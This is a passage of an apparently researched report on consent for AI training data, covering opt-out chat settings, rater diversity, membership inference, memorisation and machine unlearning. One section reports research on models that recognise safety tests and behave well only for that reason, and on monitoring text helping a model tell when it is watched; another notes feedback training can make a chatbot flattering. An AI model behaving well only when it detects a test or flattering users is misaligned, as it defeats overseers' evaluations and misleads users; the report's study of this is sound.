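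No experiment has tested how a particular group's refusal affects a model's values. The predictions for news sites, safety researchers and language communities are therefore inferences from the most closely related experiments.

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a developer who respects refusals will probably train on less accurate news. Fan and colleagues' filtered model was more easily fooled by altered claims, which is consistent with this. The effect on honesty is less certain. Good newspapers name their sources, distinguish allegations from facts and print corrections. If a model learns how to behave from human writers, losing those pages could make it more likely to make claims it cannot support.

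Tice's results make this plausible, because changing descriptions of behaviour changed the models' answers. But the documents in that study described AI systems, and nobody has shown that a model picks up the habits of human journalists in the same way. The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining also ended up better than the baseline, so a larger share of misinformation might make it easier to train a model to recognise falsehoods. The most likely result is a small loss of accuracy, and the effect on honesty is unclear.

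A test would need three models with identical post-training:

- one trained on the full corpus;
- one trained without the news sites that refuse;
- one trained without an equal amount of news chosen at random.

The last model would show whether any difference comes from who refused or from having less news. To separate honesty from knowledge, researchers could ask questions that all three models answer correctly, then have a user insist on a wrong answer and count how often each model switches to that answer. They could also ask about invented events and check which models say they have no information about them. The three models would cost about $105,000 at Tice's prices, although repeating the training to rule out chance would multiply that.

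### When AI safety authors refuse

Tice's results suggest that models could become either better or worse aligned if people who write about AI safety refused to let their work be used for training. Much of this work describes AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power. Removing all text about AI reduced misaligned answers, so removing these descriptions might help. But safety writers also explain why such behaviour is wrong and what a trustworthy system would do instead, and adding examples of good behaviour helped far more than filtering did. If safety researchers refused while film sites and tabloids did not, the remaining text about AI could include descriptions of rogue machines without these explanations.

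The effect would probably be small either way. If safety authors supplied a tenth of the text about AI and half of them refused, the corpus would lose 5% of that text, while Tice's filter was designed to remove nearly all of it. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text removed, misaligned answers would change by less than one percentage point before post-training, and by even less afterwards. A developer could also generate its own examples of good behaviour, as both research teams did.

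People who write about AI safety may have a good reason, unrelated to payment, to refuse to let models train on their work. A model that has learned about a test may recognise it and behave well only for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not know about it. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is being watched. Keeping such text out of training data could make safety tests more reliable, even if it had no effect on the model's values.

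Researchers could test this by removing only safety authors' pages from one corpus and an equal amount of fiction about dangerous AI from another. They should test the models on longer tasks with tools as well as on two-option questions, though the longer tasks would require larger models than Tice's. They should also check whether each model can recognise published tests, since a fall in misbehaviour would mean little if the model had recognised the test.

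### When a language community refuses

When speakers of a small language refuse to let their recordings be used for training, as Te Hiku Media did with its Māori recordings, the clearest risk is that they could be left with a chatbot that is less competent in their language. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that models perform worse in languages other than English and in dialects with little text online. Balanced data in later training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

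If a language community refused consent, pages in its language by outsiders would remain. The study of African American Language shows how this could distort a model's picture of a community. Deas and colleagues found that texts in the dialect included song lyrics and companies' social media posts imitating it. They judged that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 might be unsuitable for a model to reproduce and could reinforce stereotypes. If native speakers withdrew their writing, imitations and outsiders' descriptions would make up a larger share of the remaining text.

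*Helpfulness Hurts* found that values taught in midtraining could carry over from one language to another. A model might therefore answer a Māori speaker with the manners and moral assumptions of English-language text. If asked who should care for a sick parent, for example, it could give kind, grammatical advice that ignores what the speaker's community expects of a family. This risk is plausible, but none of the experiments measured it.

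When a language community withholds its writing from AI training, testing how this affects a model's values raises another consent problem, because researchers would need the withheld text. A community organisation could run the experiment on computers it controls and delete the weights afterwards. It could train one model on all the available text in the language, another without the community's own writing and a third without outsiders' writing. Native speakers could then rate the models' answers to moral questions without knowing which model had produced them. Asking the same questions in English would show whether the models' advice changes with the language.

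## Consent for chat logs and human feedback

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, later training undid much of the effect of changing the pretraining text. Developers use chatbot conversations and people's ratings of the answers in that later stage to teach a model which answers are good. Refusing consent could therefore matter more for this data than for text from the open web. Asking for consent is also much easier, because chatbot users have accounts.

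### How ratings teach a model

Chats can supply examples for supervised fine-tuning. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether the Gemini chatbot's answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve later ones.

Ratings often train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

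$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The developer adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

Suppose a man asks a model whether to tell his sick father how the illness will end, and 1,000 users compare two answers. Of these users, 450 prefer the advice to tell him plainly, and 550 prefer the advice to wait until he asks. The score for telling minus the score for waiting is ln(450/550), or about −0.20, so the model learns to advise waiting. Now suppose that 10% of the users who prefer telling and 40% of those who prefer waiting have switched off training. The developer sees 405 votes for telling and 330 for waiting, the difference becomes about +0.20, and the model learns to advise telling him plainly.

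In general, if $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the shares of each side that permit training, refusals move the gap by $\ln(a_A/a_B)$. The numbers here are invented, and refusals can reverse only fairly close votes. But a developer that looked only at the permitted ratings could not notice the reversal.

### Six developers' privacy policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what six American developers' policies let them do with users' chats. The Stanford team took the main privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, followed the links in them, and opened accounts to collect the notices shown to new users, which gave them 28 documents in total. They sorted the contents by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each document.

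The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but announced a change shortly before the study came out. Four of the six companies appeared to include teenagers' chats. Only Microsoft described removing names and other identifying details from users' chats before training.

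Business customers got better terms than ordinary users. OpenAI, for example, did not train on organisations' chats unless they opted in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which ordinary users must find a setting to get the privacy that paying organisations have by default. If hospitals, law firms and schools use business accounts, models will also be trained on fewer conversations in which professionals correct a chatbot's mistakes.

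Finding the terms took effort even for researchers. OpenAI's were spread over six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions.

### The settings in 2026

Most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default in September 2026, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). But the details have changed since King's study. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's notice as updated in October 2026, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) and a Microsoft privacy FAQ.

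| Developer | Training on personal accounts | How to refuse | What a refusal leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | A switch in the settings, or a temporary chat | The whole conversation, if the user rates an answer |
| Google | On by default | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats; anonymised data made from chats |
| Anthropic | Users must choose a setting | A switch in the settings, or an incognito chat | Chats flagged for safety; conversations the user rates |
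| Microsoft | On by default, except for certain groups | A switch in the settings | Human review, which users cannot turn off |

Anthropic differs most from the picture in King's study. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. King and colleagues count this arrangement for consent as an opt-out, while Anthropic presents it as a choice. Which description fits better depends on how the choice appears on the screen. Users' answers are reasonable evidence of what they want if they must pick yes or no, but less so if the switch is already set to yes, because many will click past it. Clubic's *Anthropic change les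 règles pour Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026, partly to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

Microsoft once promised not to train on uploaded files, whatever a user's settings, but its later FAQ lists them as training data, after steps to remove identifying details. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* also ruled out training on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice". Microsoft's later list of excluded places includes no European country, so that exemption seems to have ended.

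King's account of Amazon and Meta dates from May 2025, and their terms may have changed since then too. At that time Meta offered no clear way to opt out. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) still lists Meta AI among the services that collect conversations to improve their answers.

The exception for feedback weakens a user's refusal to share the data that is most useful for alignment. Suppose a woman has switched off training, then clicks thumbs down because ChatGPT gave her bad advice about her depression. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation. At Google, the same click can release her last 24 hours of chats, including any files and content from connected apps in them. Clicking is a clear action, so it is better evidence of consent than silence. But she probably meant to complain about one answer, and the thumbs-down button gives her little indication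 that she is sharing more.

Users who refuse can also lose features. Turning off Google's Keep activity setting, for example, disconnects Gemini from Gmail and other Workspace apps. Google relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on typed chats, and European users can object to this. For voice recordings and live video, Google asks for consent and leaves the setting off until the user agrees. A large company can therefore run an opt-in and an opt-out in the same product. Google presumably considers recordings more sensitive, but a typed conversation about an illness can be just as private.

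### Who is missing from the chats

Developers explain in their help pages how to opt out, but they don't say how many people have. King and colleagues expect most users to stay in unless a clear prompt or an easy switch leads them to refuse. They base this on general research about defaults, not on counts of chatbot users who opted out. The medical studies also suggest this, but their rates varied too much with how people were asked to provide an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini.

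Some gaps in the data are certain because developers choose to exclude some users' chats. Microsoft does not train on the chats of people under 18, people who have not signed in, or anyone in Brazil, China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Three of those countries are among the ten most populous. Microsoft argues in its FAQ that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. By that reasoning, Copilot should learn less from its users about how Nigerians and Brazilians talk, although web pages and paid raters could fill part of the gap.

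The skew from individual refusals is harder to guess. People who understand privacy settings may be more educated or more technical than average. They may also have more reason to hide what they write, for example from an abusive husband who reads their email. Temporary and incognito chats also let the same person permit training on a recipe and withhold a conversation about a miscarriage. The developer would then have plenty of data from that user but none on the subject where tact matters most. A low opt-out rate would not rule this out, because it doesn't show which conversations users withhold.

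When developers strip personal data from the remaining chats, they can also lose useful information. A name rarely affects whether an answer is good, but removing details about a user's health or religion, which Microsoft treats as sensitive, might hide why the user preferred an answer.

### Messages from people who never agreed

A user can agree to training on a chat, but a chat often involves other people. If the man with the sick father pastes in his sister's email about the diagnosis and asks how to reply, he has shared her words and their father's medical details. AI agents greatly increase this sharing, because an agent with access to an email account can read years of messages to carry out one task.

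On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* that several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private message services. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to train on private communications. The Commission called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, such as health details, though talks on that subject continue.

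The Commission obtained promises from companies it did not name, rather than issuing a binding decision that a court could test. It has said it will take further action if necessary. The promises cover Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, so Americans' messages may not have the same protection.

This is stricter than the Commission's position on Meta's training on public posts, which it did not block. The difference makes sense because the sister wrote to one person and probably does not know that her brother uses an agent. A right to object is therefore of little use to her, and her brother cannot consent on her behalf.

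A rule about private messages still leaves some cases unresolved. If the agent summarises the sister's email in the chat, a developer might treat the summary as part of an ordinary conversation. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but may include material that somebody copies into the chat. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about other people when a user asks Gemini to summarise an email. The rule also doesn't cover a user who describes his father's illness in his own words, because no message is involved, yet the father is no better informed than the sister.

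Nobody has measured what a model loses when it is trained without private messages. These messages could be valuable data for alignment because they show how people comfort, refuse and apologise to one another when no stranger is watching. A developer could pay everyone in a conversation to share it, or have people write realistic messages. Either would cost more than using customers' messages without consent, but everyone involved would have agreed.

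### What changes when the raters change

PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, is an example of asking for consent properly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ethics board approved the study, and that 1,500 people born in 75 countries gave informed consent and received £9 an hour. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and matched the British and American groups to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender.

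Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they think an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. An anonymous code links every rating to the participant's survey, so researchers can see how different groups rated the same models.

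The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Among American participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Chance may explain part of this, since random groups of 100 participants also disagreed considerably about the top ten models. The ranking also depended on the type of conversation. The open model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

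Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses for everybody:

1. They drew a group of raters, such as 100 American men, and found the model with that group's highest average rating.
2. They measured how much other Americans liked that model.
3. They repeated this many times with groups of different sizes and kinds.

Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of men also tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that scored better with the population as a whole than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but non-white people were worse off with these models. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when Americans chose among the answers on offer.

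The models date from 2023, and participants chose among existing models instead of training a new one. Still, the experiment is the closest available evidence on how refusals would affect feedback. A chatbot company has so many users that refusals are unlikely to leave it with too small a sample. But if one group refused much more often than others, the company would be relying on the choices of the remaining groups, as Kirk's team did deliberately.

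### Answers that nobody offered

Raters can express a preference only among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. The team selected three of the answers to reflect different values, such as traditional religious beliefs, secular reasoning and a balance of the two.

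Preferences varied widely within each country. But when the team gave the same requests to 21 language models in English, the answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The exact figure is uncertain because another language model sorted the answers, and it agreed with the team's labels 80% to 91% of the time.

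Some users who write that they are struggling with a loss would like an answer that speaks to their faith, and others would not. If all four candidate answers are secular, believers must choose a secular one, and their ratings will look like a preference for secular answers. When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

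Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used that method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. They balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation of the choice. They also found that standard training methods could not learn the full range of values from PRISM's original answers because, although PRISM's participants were varied, the models' answers were too similar.

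Developers can lose views again when they combine the ratings. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups, who gave informed consent and received at least the minimum wage. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. A system that keeps only the winning answer would discard the others. For example, a model might learn to date Malaysia's independence only to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and not to 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined it in the new country of Malaysia.

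The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers reflect real differences in outlook.

Consent and representativeness are therefore separate. All 20 Malaysians agreed to take part, but 20 people cannot represent a country. An opt-out that hardly anyone notices could cover almost every kind of user with very little actual agreement. Even with a representative sample of people who consented, a model can still learn narrow values if the answers they choose from are too similar or the developer keeps only the winning answer.

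### Paid raters or ordinary users

Paid raters know what they are contributing to, and researchers can balance the sample by age, sex or country. But their situation is artificial. A PRISM participant who asks how to comfort a bereaved friend may have no such friend, and so no way to find out whether the advice works. PRISM also limited answers to about 50 words and asked participants to raise controversial subjects. These conditions may explain why OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models and often ask about programming. The participants also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

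Ordinary users don't always give wiser ratings, even though they bring real problems and return after trying the advice. A man who asks whether he was right to shout at his sister may give a higher rating to an answer that agrees with him. Kirk and colleagues warn that preferences can conflict with people's own interests, as when participants want a model to seem more human despite evidence of harm. Training on such ratings could make a chatbot more pleasing and less honest, even if everyone fully consents.

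A developer's users speak far more languages and use AI in far more situations than the participants in PRISM, who all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers more languages but only five countries. A developer's users aren't representative either, because they don't include people who cannot afford the service, dislike AI or live where it is unavailable.

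Both paid raters and chatbot users can face pressure to agree. People who rely on online tasks for income may accept terms that a richer person would refuse, though they can see the full terms and turn down one study without losing anything else. A chatbot user who refuses may have to give up connected apps. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as a way of making people feel guilty for refusing. Kirk and colleagues admit that even PRISM offers only limited participation, since raters do not usually share in the profits their feedback makes possible.

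King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require an opt-in. This would probably still leave developers enough data for alignment. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if 1% had agreed, 7 million people would have supplied data, more than 4,000 times as many as took part in PRISM. A better objection than a shortage of data is that the people who agree might differ from other users, perhaps by being keener on AI or less worried about privacy.

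A company could measure that by inviting a random sample of its users, including some who have switched off training, to rate a fixed set of answers for pay. A form would explain how the company would use the ratings. Comparing the two groups would show whether the people who refuse training want different answers, without the company opening any chats they had withheld. Some people would decline the invitation, so reminders would help, as they do in hospitals. The company could then reweight the ratings, or recruit more people from underrepresented groups, before training the next model.

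## Technical tests of finding and removing data in trained weights

A company that asks its users for consent before training can still act on their answers. After training, refusing consent for an item only matters if someone can show that the developer used it and the developer can remove its influence from the weights. In tests, researchers have found both far easier for a large collection than for one person's page.

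### Searching the training data

The best proof is the training data itself, where a developer has published it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that the open model Olmo 2 had not been trained on. They searched all 13 components of its released training data (8.3 tebibytes) for any run of 40 or more words that matched their candidate documents, and dropped 156 candidates. The journalist in the earlier example could search for the article about the rare disease in the same way, and would also find the copy on the news site that reposted it.

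Such a search misses short quotations and heavy paraphrases, and it works only for the few models whose training data is public. For other models, an outsider has to look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour.

### Passages a model can reproduce

Memorisation tests look for text that the model can repeat, which is the most obvious trace of training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. For each passage, they measured the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book. That probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

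Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. The table gives the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce at least half the time, or at least once in a hundred attempts.

| Model | Book | At least 50% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.4% |
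| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.1% | 0.4% |

All three models had trained on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both *1984* and the *Harry Potter* book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of *1984*, so an average over the collection hides how much memorisation varies between books. Researchers also recovered a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B.

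To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, too late for Llama to have been trained on them. The test flagged only copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of the novels, no other passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, so a threshold of one in a thousand is cautious.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting thousands of nearly verbatim words of the same *Harry Potter* book from each of four models. The longest unbroken passages were 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. Developers have since replaced all four models.

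A long match is strong evidence that a model trained on the text, but it doesn't show which copy the model trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible.

The absence of a match proves even less, since the test barely detected *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data of all three models in the table. Results also depend on the test's sensitivity. A more sensitive version raised the measured share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* memorised by Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

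Repetition explains much of the variation in how well models memorise texts. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights after inserting book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data up to 256 times each. The models memorised a text better the more often it occurred relative to the size of the corpus. A model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them in the last quarter remembered more than usual.

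The biographies are the closest match to the patient's situation. After 16 repetitions in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-weight model could fill in a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when given only a name. Models trained on paraphrased biographies still produced the details, so rewording gave little protection. One mention of the patient in one article would probably leave little to find, but the risk grows if other sites retell her story.

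### Membership inference

A model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. It usually assigns slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't, and membership inference uses this difference to test whether an item was in the training data. Some text, such as a form letter, gets a high probability even from models that weren't trained on it, so the better tests compare the model with reference models that weren't trained on the item.

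Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this approach at close to the largest practical scale, training more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training item above a random item from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size.

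Of the 1,000 items that the test ranked as most likely to have been in the training data, 287 had not been there. That is fewer than the roughly 500 errors expected from guessing, but too many to justify accusing a company. Hayes and colleagues also found that the 713 correctly identified items were no easier to reproduce, and that the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Membership inference and memorisation tests therefore detect different traces, and a negative result on one is only weak evidence of a negative result on the other.

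Banaei's team ran a cleaner experiment on a real training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by subject, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into a 50-billion-token stage of Olmo 2's training. They used the Allen Institute's own run of the same stage as the reference because it differed only in the inserted documents.

For documents that the model was trained on once, the AUC was 0.767. But when the team set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged only 1% of unused documents, it correctly flagged just 3.8% of the used ones. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 pages, of which a developer used 200. The test would flag about 8 of those 200 and about 998 of the others, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged pages would actually have been used.

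The share of scientific papers detected at the same false-alarm rate also rose steeply with repetition, although each figure for repeated papers is based on only about 100 pairs.

| Times the model saw the paper | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Short posts from Stack Exchange were easier to detect than papers. With a threshold set for these posts, the test detected 52% of them after one exposure. This is encouraging for forum members, but the test needed the ideal reference model and a supply of similar posts that the developer had not used. Tests without a reference model did little better than chance.

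If a publisher can match used documents from a collection with comparable unused ones, Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a weaker reference, the model as it stood before the final training stage, the test needs 87 pairs.

The unused documents have to be comparable to the ones being tested. When the team compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on many similar papers, which made all papers easier for it to predict. A newspaper that compared its old articles with this year's would risk the same mistake, because the news has changed. Publishers could keep some randomly chosen pages offline from the start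 to allow a fair comparison if a dispute arises.

After the full official post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. Data from later training stages may be even easier to detect. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, at a 1% false-alarm rate. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the test requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which chatbot companies rarely release. If the result holds for current chatbots, a person's chat logs used in fine-tuning would be easier to detect than the same person's old blog posts used in earlier training.

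### Marker texts

Owners can also prepare evidence in advance by planting a marker text, a passage that occurs nowhere else, in a work. Early markers were odd strings of characters, which a developer's cleaning software may delete. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead uses plausible passages that describe an invented subject and several of its attributes. The models memorised these invented facts and kept them through further pretraining and fine-tuning. An owner can then test a chatbot by asking it about the invented subject, without access to the weights.

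*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a subtler marker for fine-tuning datasets. The owner has a language model reword the dataset so that its word choices follow a statistical pattern determined by a secret key, then publishes the reworded version. A model fine-tuned on that version tends to repeat the pattern in its answers, and the owner can use the key to test for it.

Markers avoid the hardest part of membership inference, because a model can only learn an invented fact from the marked work or a copy of it. They don't help with works that are already online without one. Because copies also contain the marker, a correct answer about the invented subject would show that the developer used the text, but not that its crawler had ignored the owner's refusal. Markers also put falsehoods on the web, so a patients' association could safely invent someone who made a small donation in 1987, but should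 not invent a symptom.

### What counts as removal

Once an owner has shown that a model used some data, the next difficulty is to say what removing it would mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend a strict definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Write $\text{Train}(D)$ for that whole range of possible models with their probabilities. Exact unlearning is a procedure that changes a trained model so that

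$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \text{Train}(D \setminus F),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The changed model must be indistinguishable from one that the developer retrained from scratch without $F$.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In one common version, for any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta,$$

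and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome could be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Much of what researchers call unlearning aims at neither standard, as Yoon and colleagues complain. Some methods train the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, and others train it to answer "I don't know". Output filters block certain answers before they reach the user, but don't change the weights. A filter can score perfectly on a test that only counts how often the model repeats the forgotten answers, while the retrained model might score worse because it could still give a partly correct answer from other sources.

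The definition covers skills and conduct as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned to reason from mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. Blocking those solutions would leave the skill intact. Similarly, a chatbot that learned how to comfort people partly from the carers' forum may keep that manner long after it stops quoting the posts. Exact unlearning would require the manner to change too, unless a model retrained without the posts would have learned it elsewhere.

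*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. Its example for images is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed Disney pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs of the character, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. Similarly, a model retrained without any page about the patient might still guess her illness from what it knows about similar patients and the details in a user's question.

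Suppressing outputs leaves the data's influence in the weights, and the developer may have to keep a patient's name on a list to block it. Bogen and colleagues add that suppression may not be a relevant remedy if the complaint is a lack of consent. That seems right, since a filter doesn't help a journalist who objects to their work having been used in training.

### Whether forgotten text comes back

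A small change to a model may bring back knowledge that a method has only suppressed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tested this with news articles that models had apparently forgotten. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of the articles, knowledge of them returned strikingly for every existing method in the comparison. The paper's new method resisted this better. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces another method, reports that forgotten material also came back in its models of 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

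These results look worse than they are, because training a model on forgotten material also teaches it that material again. A fair test compares the model with one that never saw the material and checks which learns it faster. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that comparison with a Llama 2 model and fictional author biographies. Knowledge removed by common methods returned rapidly. The paper's new method slowed the return but did not match retraining without the material.

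Stronger evidence comes from changes that add nothing about the forgotten subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists studies in which the knowledge returned after training on harmless data, after a single training step, and after quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. Rounding adds no information, so an article that reappears afterwards must still have been in the weights.

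The earlier dispute about the GDPR depended partly on whether developers can reliably remove data from trained weights. On this evidence, they cannot do so for large language models without retraining. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, and treats suppression as the practical alternative. Removal is also hard to verify, because the definition compares the changed model with a retrained one, and retraining a large model just for this test is too expensive.

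### Splitting the training

Developers could make exact unlearning take less computation by planning for it. In one design, they divide the training data at random into several parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. When somebody withdraws a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 parts, one removal takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

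The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If $r$ requests fall at random, the chance that a given part escapes all of them is $(1 - 1/k)^r$, so the expected number of parts to retrain is

$$k\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{r}\right].$$

With 20 parts and 100 requests, the chance of escape is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%, and the developer has to retrain nearly everything.

| Requests handled together | Parts to retrain out of 20 | Parts to retrain out of 1,000 |
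|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 95.2 |

Handling requests one at a time would take more computation than handling them together. With the data split into 20 parts, each removal takes about a twentieth of a full training run, so a hundred separate removals take as much computation as five full runs, compared with a hundred runs without the split. Splitting therefore mainly helps a developer who must act on every request immediately. A developer who collects requests for a few months and then retrains gains almost nothing from it.

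More parts would help, but each model would then train on very little data. A thousandth of Olmo 3's training mix is about 6 billion tokens, while Fan and colleagues used 100 billion for each of their small test models. Copies make the problem worse, because a single newspaper article with ten copies scattered at random would appear in eight of the 20 parts on average.

Developers also have to choose the design before they start training, because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. But developers can group the data by source instead of assigning it to parts at random. If all the pages from one platform are in the same part, developers can remove the data of thousands of its users by retraining once.

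### Detachable modules

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model around that idea. They began with a model of 7 billion weights that had trained on public data. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, and trains an extra module beside it on the owner's own computers. The owner hands over the module and keeps the data. In the combined model, a component called the router decides which modules should handle each token. The output of a layer is then

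$$y = \sum_i w_i(x)\, M_i(x),$$

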